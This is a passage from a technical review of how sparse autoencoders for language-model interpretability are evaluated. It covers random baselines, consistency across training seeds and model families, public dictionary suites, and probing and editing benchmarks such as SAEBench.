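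This also helps explain the contrast with chess. A list of moves doesn't directly state which piece is on which square, so a model has to work it out, which a random model can't do. Coverage and board reconstruction measure the result, whereas a latent that merely recognises a word gets full credit on the fuzzing test. Heap and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the sparse structure of language matches meaningful concepts, but an important chess concept such as a fork may not be rare. Both explanations could be true.

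In small language models, interpretability scores did differ between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues had found this for a one-layer transformer, and Heap and colleagues likewise report lower scores for randomised versions of their smaller models. Heap and colleagues speculate that latents become more specific as dictionaries grow. Their dictionaries had 64 latents per dimension, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest, while Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Only the larger dictionaries had room for a separate latent for every token, which may be why the random models' scores caught up as model size increased.

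Loss recovered doesn't help with this comparison, because a random transformer predicts text terribly with or without an SAE. For the same reason, interventions can provide evidence that a random model can't, by showing that changing one latent alters a sensible prediction in the way the latent's description implies.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model, randomised parts of the SAE and prevented them from learning. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the two studies as controls for different sources of apparent interpretability, with the random transformer testing what the model contributes and the random dictionary testing what training the SAE contributes.

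The three versions restricted training in different ways. In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In the frozen encoder, the rows that determine when latents fire stayed random, but training could still change the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

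The main comparison used SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing test classifies a concept from the single best latent. The editing test changes one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

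These figures combine the best results of different baselines. The full results for BatchTopK show that no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
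| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly on editing, while the editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on probing. Across two SAE designs and three layers from two language models, with three training runs per version, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The paper says that roughly a quarter of these comparisons showed no significant difference, but its counts add up to 19 of 60, or nearly a third. By either figure, trained SAEs were significantly better in most comparisons, so "match" is too strong a word for those results.

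Many of the gaps are still small. Chanin reran the SAEBench tests on one unchanged SAE and estimated how far apart two single scores must be to count as different. The threshold was 0.035 for probing with one latent, so scores of 0.69 and 0.72 would not count as different. For automated interpretability it was 0.016, so a gap of 0.03 would count as real, although the noise in Korznikov and colleagues' setup may not be the same.

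Editing scores need a separate baseline. On Llama 3 8B, one of the frozen dictionaries had collapsed. It explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.50, the same as guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. This is probably because the editing score averages whether the intended fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5.

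The fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.53 on Llama and 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma. These scores are so close to 0.5 that similar scores from random dictionaries provide almost no evidence about whether they are as good as trained ones. Layer 12 is more informative because, if doing nothing scores about 0.5, the frozen decoder kept only a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement there.

### What freezing leaves free to learn

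Another objection is that freezing a random decoder still lets the encoder learn to fire on coherent concepts. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. So a latent with a random decoder direction can score highly on interpretability, and a high score doesn't show that its firing pattern is arbitrary.

The frozen encoder is a stricter control for these two scores, and it did show a gap. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Its probing accuracy of 0.64 is probably largely due to selection, since almost any concept will correlate with some of 73,728 random firing patterns. Korznikov and colleagues make the same point about dictionary size.

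Much of the paper's case depends on how random the soft-frozen decoder is, because it came closest to the trained SAE on reconstruction, interpretability and editing. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the latents can't have aligned with real features and must succeed by combining nearly random directions.

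That calculation sets the bar too high. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows the latent to move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

In 2,304 dimensions, a real feature is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to r. If u points along that feature, the latent's similarity to it is about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a direction far closer to a feature than chance would allow, and the encoder is free to learn exactly when the latent should fire.

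The objection that soft-frozen decoders can still move towards features is therefore sound, though the geometry shows only that they could, not that they did. The team's own test with tighter limits fits this reading only partly. The largest possible similarity to a perpendicular feature falls from 0.60 to 0.44 when the limit is 0.9, and to 0.31 when it is 0.95:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
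|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

All three scores fell as the limit tightened, but probing and editing fell only slightly. Even 0.31 is about 15 times the typical similarity of random directions, so the latents may still have had enough freedom to learn something. Or the scores may barely depend on the directions, as Korznikov and colleagues believe. Measuring how far the soft-frozen latents had moved towards the directions found by a fully trained SAE would help decide between these explanations.

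Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing it with them on each metric separately. This is good advice because, in their table, the baseline to beat depends on the claim. It is the frozen encoder for claims about when latents fire and the frozen decoder for claims about their directions.

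## Repeated training runs and different model families

Researchers can also test a dictionary by training it again with the same language model, text and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the SAE's starting weights. If SAEs find the features a model uses, the two runs should return mostly the same latents. Similarly, if many concepts are useful for predicting text, dictionaries for two separately trained models should share many latents.

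### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one dictionary might correspond to latent 7,000 in another. Researchers pair them by the cosine similarity of their directions. Suppose that dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A₂ | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A₃ | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

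The simplest method pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B. This gives similarities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, but it uses B₁ twice and leaves out B₂. A one-to-one assignment uses every latent once and maximises the total similarity. Here it pairs A₁ with B₁, A₂ with B₂ and A₃ with B₃, for a total of 2.00. With a threshold of 0.7, the simplest method finds matches for all three latents in A, but the one-to-one assignment finds matches for only two.

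The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every possible pairing. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They call a latent shared if it gets the same counterpart both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case, and an orphan otherwise. The shared fraction was essentially the same when they used the simplest method instead, so cases like A₁ and A₂ seem to be rare.

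A similarity of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46°, would almost never occur by chance. Activations in the small model Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions, and the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given one would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the similarities instead of counting matches. Their mean correlation coefficient is

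MCC = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_σ(i))|

where *n* is the number of latents, aᵢ and bⱼ are decoder directions, and σ is the best one-to-one assignment. In the example it is 2.00/3, or 0.67.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but only 42% of the latents were shared. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. On average, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. This percentage fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that doesn't.

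The shared fraction also fell when they increased the dictionary size or the number of active latents (L0), and rose with longer training. The effect of L0 is evidence against absorption as the main cause of the orphans. Absorption is less common at a higher L0, so if it were the main cause, the shared fraction should have risen.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of the same Pythia model, and the TopK SAEs reached a mean correlation of 0.80. They argue that researchers should routinely report consistency and treat it as a goal. Without consistency, a team that retrains its SAE has to interpret all the latents again, and another team may not be able to replicate a finding about one of them.

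The mean similarity of 0.80 and the shared fraction of 42% measure different things, because about the same mean can occur with very different fractions of latents above the 0.7 threshold. All the latents would pass if every pair had a similarity of 0.80, but only a third would pass if a third of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had similarities just under 0.7.

Song and colleagues also report that 83% of latents in one pair of TopK dictionaries had a similarity above 0.58. Their dictionaries were therefore probably more consistent, though several choices contributed to this. The dictionaries had half as many latents, and the score doesn't include the encoder. For each design, the team also tried many training settings, ran each three times and kept the setting with the highest consistency. A researcher can reach 0.80 by tuning for consistency, but 42% may be closer to what happens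 without such tuning.

Consistency also depends on how often a latent fires. In the Pythia dictionaries that Song and colleagues trained, latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens averaged a similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts, while those that fired more than 26,700 times per million averaged 0.96. Larger dictionaries usually have more rare latents, which could explain much of the decline in consistency as dictionaries grow.

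### Which designs are most stable

Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent architectures, but Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs had more overlap than TopK SAEs.

The most detailed evidence comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues' *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, differing only in their starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if in at most 5%.

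They compared several designs with 16,384 latents on the same layer. HierarchicalTopK, in the table below, trains one SAE for many sparsity levels at once.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
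| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At a similar L0, the designs that reconstructed activations better had fewer stable latents. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain ReLU's higher share of stable latents, though. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explained 85.6% of the variance and had 76.4% stable latents, while a TopK SAE explained 86.2% and had 61.9%.

This supports Paulo and Belrose's result for ReLU. Song and colleagues may have got the opposite ranking because many latents in their ReLU SAEs fired very rarely, which lowered the average. A researcher choosing a design for consistency should probably test it at the intended size and sparsity instead of relying on either ranking.

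More training doesn't remove the instability. In the TopK setting, the unstable fraction fell early in training but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, instead added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M, and the fraction of live latents shared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35% with the penalty. But the penalty also left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents live at the sparsest setting, so the number of shared latents rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by finding a better dictionary size, but they didn't compare it with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents.

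The amount of training data matters more for consistency than for reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. But by the strict test on both encoder and decoder, BatchTopK SAEs shared only 2% of their latents with the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. ReLU SAEs shared 28% and 47%.

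These percentages may be higher than runs with different seeds would give. The paper lists three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). This is very unlikely to happen by chance in dictionaries with thousands of latents, so the runs probably started from the same weights.

One of those pairs shows why the similarity threshold is necessary. The encoder and decoder assignments agreed on it, but its average similarity was below 0.2. The 5-million-token latent responded to the word "average" in mathematical text, while the reference latent responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

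### What the unstable latents represent

Unstable latents could be noise or different descriptions of the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation.

Unstable latents in their main experiment were individually less important than stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but the reconstruction and the model's predictions still worsened much less than when they switched off the stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. In a test with 100 latents, GPT-5 told stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy from the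 descriptions alone.

However, the directions of unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space from one run to another. To show how this can happen, the team created 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. A few directions are enough to rebuild every point in a plane, and many different sets of directions do this about equally well. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, although each run represented roughly the same plane.

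In GPT-2, the unstable latents were much less concentrated. By a measure called effective rank, they occupied about 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. An equal number of stable latents occupied about 80%. The synthetic experiment shows a mechanism that could cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable latent.

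### What recurrence is evidence for

Orphans, the latents without a close match in another run, can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 in a detection test, but its counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. On average, latents that recurred in more runs were easier to describe, though many that appeared in only one run also had high scores. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents.

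Song and colleagues show with synthetic data that runs can disagree even when they recover the features well. They gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 features. The average similarity was 0.95 between true features and their matched latents, but only 0.77 between two runs. With twice as many latents as features, there are several good candidates for the same feature, and each run can learn different ones.

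Their theoretical argument for consistency is weaker than it may seem. They adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from order and scaling, if both reconstruct certain data exactly with *k* active latents and meet a condition on their directions. For *n* latents, this guarantee needs k·C(n, k)² suitable examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* latents out of *n*. Their smallest synthetic test had 16 latents and *k* = 3, so the guarantee needed 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples, but the test used 50,000. TopK still recovered the features, with a mean correlation of 0.97 to the true ones, so far fewer examples can be enough in practice. The theorem also doesn't guarantee agreement on real activations, because SAEs don't reconstruct them exactly.

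Recurrence doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, either. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time researchers run it on the same data, whether or not the model uses them. SAEs can also make the same mistake across runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that too low an L0 makes latents mix features, yet in the tests on GPT-2, TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 had more stable latents than those with an L0 of 80. If they are right, choosing the SAE with the most stable latents could favor one whose L0 is low enough to mix features.

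Recurrence can distinguish a trained model from a random one, which average interpretability scores fail to do. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Many latents still had high interpretability scores, as in earlier work on random transformers, but the stable fraction fell sharply. A high stable fraction is therefore evidence that the dictionary reflects something the model learned in training. It is weaker evidence about any particular latent, since this test doesn't show how the model uses that latent.

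### Public dictionary suites

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so several teams have released the ones they trained. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen models, covers every layer of seven models, 272 layers in total, with two dictionaries per layer. A June 2026 release by He and colleagues covers Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions. Details of the other three suites below come from a comparison by He and colleagues, which doesn't list L0, reconstruction scores or interpretability scores.

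| Suite | Models | Sites | Latents per dictionary | L0 | Design | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16K–256K | | JumpReLU | Proprietary |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16K–256K | | JumpReLU | Proprietary |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | 32K, 128K | | TopK | SlimPajama |
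| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | 32K–128K | 50, 100 | TopK | Proprietary |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP (8B: residual stream, first nine layers only) | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu |

He and colleagues plot explained variance and the increase in the model's loss for each layer of the two smaller models, but they leave broader tests of interpretability to future work. The "millions of interpretable features" in their title evidently refers to the total number of latents, not the number shown to be interpretable. Their larger dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B alone contain 28 × 3 × 65,536, or about 5.5 million, latents at each L0.

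Scores within this release are comparable because the team used the same text and procedure throughout. On Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved the model's predictions better than those on attention outputs. For the residual stream and MLP outputs, the results were good in layers 0 and 1, worse in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually better. On attention outputs, the larger dictionary was less reliable from layer to layer than the smaller one at the same L0. The team suggests that the larger dictionary splits stable latents into less consistent ones, but didn't test this.

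Scores from different suites are much harder to compare. They can depend on how each team handles the few tokens that have extremely large activations in some models. Suppose 999 tokens each contribute 1 to the variance and one unusual token contributes 10,000. An SAE that reconstructs only the unusual token explains 10,000/10,999, or 91%, of the variance. If another team excludes that token, the same SAE explains none of the remaining variance. *Qwen-Scope* describes such outliers, especially on the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and leaves them out of training.

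The increase in loss is also hard to compare across model families because they divide text into tokens differently. A loss per token covers more text in a model with longer tokens, so researchers should first convert it to a loss per character or byte. Interpretability scores are comparable only if one team scores all the dictionaries the same way.

Even the two Qwen releases, which both include Qwen3-1.7B, differ in training text, SAE design, dictionary size and L0, and one uses the base model while the other uses the instruction-tuned version. Within Qwen-Scope, the dictionaries for the two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are also hard to compare. The wider dictionary has a higher L0, so a difference between the two could come from either width or L0.

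A fairer comparison uses one training procedure on several models. Gerasimov and colleagues did this to measure the fraction of latents that were unstable across seeds. With 16,384 latents in a middle layer, the fraction was 8.0% for GPT-2, 6.2% for Pythia-160M and 1.3% for Gemma 2 2B. With 65,536 latents, it fell to 5.1% for GPT-2 but rose to 46.8% for Pythia-160M. It also varied widely by layer. In GPT-2 with the smaller dictionary, it fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. These results don't support any general ranking of model families.

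Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed. Other researchers had used these SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and some of the agreement they found could come from the shared starting weights.

### Matching latents across models

The cosine similarity of two directions means nothing if they belong to different models, because each model has its own activation space. Researchers instead run both models on the same text and compare when latents fire. (A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on both models.)

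*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention. Mamba instead carries information forward in a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset, so differences between them should come mainly from architecture and chance.

The team trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer. For each Pythia latent, they searched all layers of Mamba for the latent whose strength had the highest correlation with it over 1 million tokens. They ran the same search on a second Pythia model trained with another seed, and on a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia:

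| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAE's training run | 0.81 |
| The language model's seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Mamba) | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a correlation of 1 appears even when the language model is the same. Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the model's seed did. This comparison slightly favours Mamba, because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each latent had twice as many candidates to match. Matches tended to occur at the same relative depth, with layer *l* in Pythia matching a layer near 2*l* in Mamba.

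Wang and colleagues used individual neurons as a baseline and found almost no similarity between the models. SAE latents therefore match better than neurons, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the match comes from learned concepts. More than 30% of Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba latent, and the closest pairs were mostly latents that fired on a single token. SAEs trained on random transformers also find such latents, and two random models given the same text could match well on them. Testing SAEs on randomised versions of both models would give a better baseline.

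More complex latents usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents can respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples, which lowers the correlation. To allow for this, the team compared each latent's best correlation in Mamba with its best correlation in the second Pythia model. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of latents. This is fairly good evidence that changing the architecture matters little more than changing the seed, at least for these two small models.

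*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests whether latents are also arranged similarly in different models. It first pairs latents whose activations are correlated, then compares the two sets of SAE weights with measures such as singular value canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of dimensions in the two spaces that vary together. This analysis can detect a common arrangement even if one space is a rotated version of the other. The paper finds similar arrangements across a range of language models. Because the comparison includes only latents with a correlated partner, it doesn't measure what fraction of a dictionary is common to both models.

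The strongest claim about universality has the weakest support. Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of 12,288 latents from Mamba-130M align with a latent from Pythia-70M. They used 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and measured overlap by the Jaccard similarity:

J = (tokens where both latents fire) / (tokens where at least one fires)

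The best matches had J values between 0.234 and 0.412. The researchers looked at the distribution before choosing to count anything above 0.35 as aligned. If two latents fire equally often, a J of 0.35 means that each fires on only about half of the tokens where the other does.

Such values can also arise by chance if the latents fire often. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens will both fire on 25%, and at least one will fire on 75%, which gives a J of 0.33. Nagaraj and colleagues counted any strength above zero as firing, so very weak activations could have raised the overlap. The lack of any close match is also suspicious, because single-token latents in the earlier Mamba comparison matched almost perfectly. They acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs, and without one, the 99.98% figure is not evidence that the two models share features.

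Their explanation for the few exceptions has a similar weakness. One Mamba latent fired on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capitalised foreign text, while its Pythia match fired only on line breaks after times in tables. The researchers suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated patterns. But the Mamba dictionary had 12,288 latents and the Pythia dictionary 32,768, so the Mamba dictionary may have had too few latents to represent each pattern separately.

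## Tests on prediction and intervention tasks

Researchers also test latents on practical tasks with a measurable result, such as detecting harmful requests or making a model write about a chosen subject. Other methods can attempt the same tasks, so these tests can show whether an SAE offers any advantage over them.

### A probing task from start to finish

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran it on 113 yes-or-no tasks. One was to decide whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". The procedure has five steps:

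1. Run each labelled sentence through the language model (Gemma 2 9B) and record the activation at the last token in one layer.
2. Pass the activations through the SAE's encoder, which gives a strength for every latent on every sentence.
3. For each latent, compare its mean strength on sentences with and without the phrase. Keep the *k* latents with the largest difference in either direction.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from those *k* strengths.
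5. Score it on sentences that played no part in the selection or the fitting.

Suppose that the training sentences gave these means (the numbers are invented):

| Latent responds to | Mean with the phrase | Mean without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of living rooms | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Furniture | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Full stops | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

With *k* = 1, the probe uses only the living-room latent. Logistic regression turns the latent's strength *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(wz + c)). If the fit gives w = 2 and c = −6, a strength of 6 gives a probability of 99.8% and a strength of 0.1 gives 0.3%. If the probe then classifies 480 of 500 new sentences correctly, its held-out accuracy is 96%.

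Kantamneni and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. A latent for living rooms reached an AUC of 0.99 by itself. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. The latent mostly detects the English words, which was not clear from its description, "mentions of living rooms".

The choice of *k* changes what the test measures. A high score with one latent means that this latent mostly represents the concept, while a probe with 100 latents could combine several that each capture only part of it. Karvonen and colleagues focus on *k* = 1 in SAEBench. All their SAEs clearly beat probes on individual coordinates of the residual stream, which had an accuracy of 0.65. But this baseline is easy to beat, since random dictionaries score nearly as well as trained ones on this test.

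### Changing latents and keeping the error

Other tests change some latents and observe the effect. An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so this has to be done carefully. If e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, f the original strengths and f′ the edited ones, the usual edit is

x′ = b + Df′ + e = x + D(f′ − f)

Adding the error e back ensures that the edit removes only the latent's contribution. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), the reconstruction is (2.8, 0.6), and the latent to be removed contributes (1, 0). Removing the latent and adding e back gives (2, 1), while leaving e out gives (1.8, 0.6). If the model's output depends only on the second number, removing the latent should not change the output, but leaving e out does. A researcher would then wrongly attribute the change to the latent.

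Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether different concepts use different latents. Researchers train a probe on the activations for each of several classes, such as professions, and find the latents that matter most to each probe. They then switch off one class's latents and measure how much accuracy every probe loses:

TPP = average loss for the targeted probe − average loss for the other probes

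If switching off the "accountant" latents lowers the accountant probe from 95% to 70% and the others from 95% to 93%, the difference is 23 points. (The formula in the SAEBench paper has the accuracies the other way round, which would make good scores negative.)

A related test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so its predictions depend on gender as well as profession. Switching off the gender latents should improve its accuracy at identifying professions in a balanced sample. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is the 15-point gain divided by the 35-point gap, or 0.43.

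RAVEL is an editing test like the one that Korznikov and colleagues used on random dictionaries. To make a model place Paris in Japan, researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy some latent strengths from Tokyo to Paris, and let the model continue. The model should then name Japan as the country but still name French as the language, and the score averages its success on the two. A mask trained on 7,000 labelled examples selects which latents to copy, so RAVEL doesn't test whether somebody could find the right latents from their descriptions. A supervised method that can also learn its own directions scores 0.87, which serves as an upper reference point.

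SAEBench makes an exception for RAVEL and leaves out the reconstruction error, because including it often lowered scores by about 0.02. The error may contain information about Paris that works against the edit. However, leaving it out means that a RAVEL score mixes the effect of the chosen latents with the effect of discarding what the SAE failed to represent.

Steering adds a latent's direction to the activation while the model writes:

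x′ = x + αm dᵢ

Here *m* is typically the latent's maximum strength, and α sets the size of the intervention. Researchers try several values of α because too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes the text incoherent.

### What SAEBench found

SAEBench has eight tests: sparse probing, TPP, spurious correlation removal, RAVEL, loss recovered, automated interpretability, absorption and unlearning. The unlearning test sets biology-related latents to negative values whenever they fire. It then measures how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology, provided its accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.

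Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-anneal. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and was trained on activations from Pythia-160M or Gemma 2 2B, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

SAEs with better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other tests. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests at typical sparsity levels, despite their weaker reconstruction. Gated SAEs did better than P-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption. The old ReLU design had the worst loss recovered, yet large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores.

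Dictionary size also had mixed effects. Larger dictionaries scored higher on loss recovered and interpretability, but for most designs they did worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal.

Some of this evidence has weakened since 2025, because Chanin advises against two of the tests, TPP and spurious correlation removal. On synthetic data, TPP scores with 10 latents had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that TPP scored SAEs from an untrained Pythia-1B above those from the trained model, but warned that the comparison might be misleading because the untrained model's probes were less accurate to begin with.

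Matryoshka SAEs also do better on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, so the main conclusion holds without these two tests. The evidence for small improvements is much weaker. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from noise. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, the best variant was different for each seed, so a team that runs the benchmark once on similar SAEs may choose one because of its random seed.

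### SAE probes against ordinary probes

SAEBench compares SAEs mostly with one another. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether someone who needs a classifier should use an SAE at all.

There is a reason to expect not. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and as Peng, Movva and colleagues note in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), they usually contain less. An SAE could still help if a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents is less likely to learn accidents of the training data. That advantage should be largest when the data are poor, so the team tested four difficult conditions:

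- few examples, from 2 to 1,024
- unbalanced classes, with positives making up 5% to 95% of examples
- wrong labels on up to half the training examples
- test data that differ from the training data, as in the French example

They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied to the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For most comparisons, they chose the method with the best validation score on each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores of the two choices. Picking the best of many SAE probes by its test score would have favoured SAEs unfairly.

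With balanced data and plenty of examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and making SAE probes available slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or unbalanced. Validation scores are unreliable with wrong labels or shifted data, so for those cases the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression again did better overall.

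An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show that an uneven comparison could produce one. When their SAE probes read only the last token, they beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only a single token. After the team added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

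Across eight SAE designs, probing scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same study, suggests that reconstruction loss may not be a great proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from different datasets for testing, with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. They expected SAE probes to cope better with the change, but an ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Single latents couldn't fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the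 new ones.

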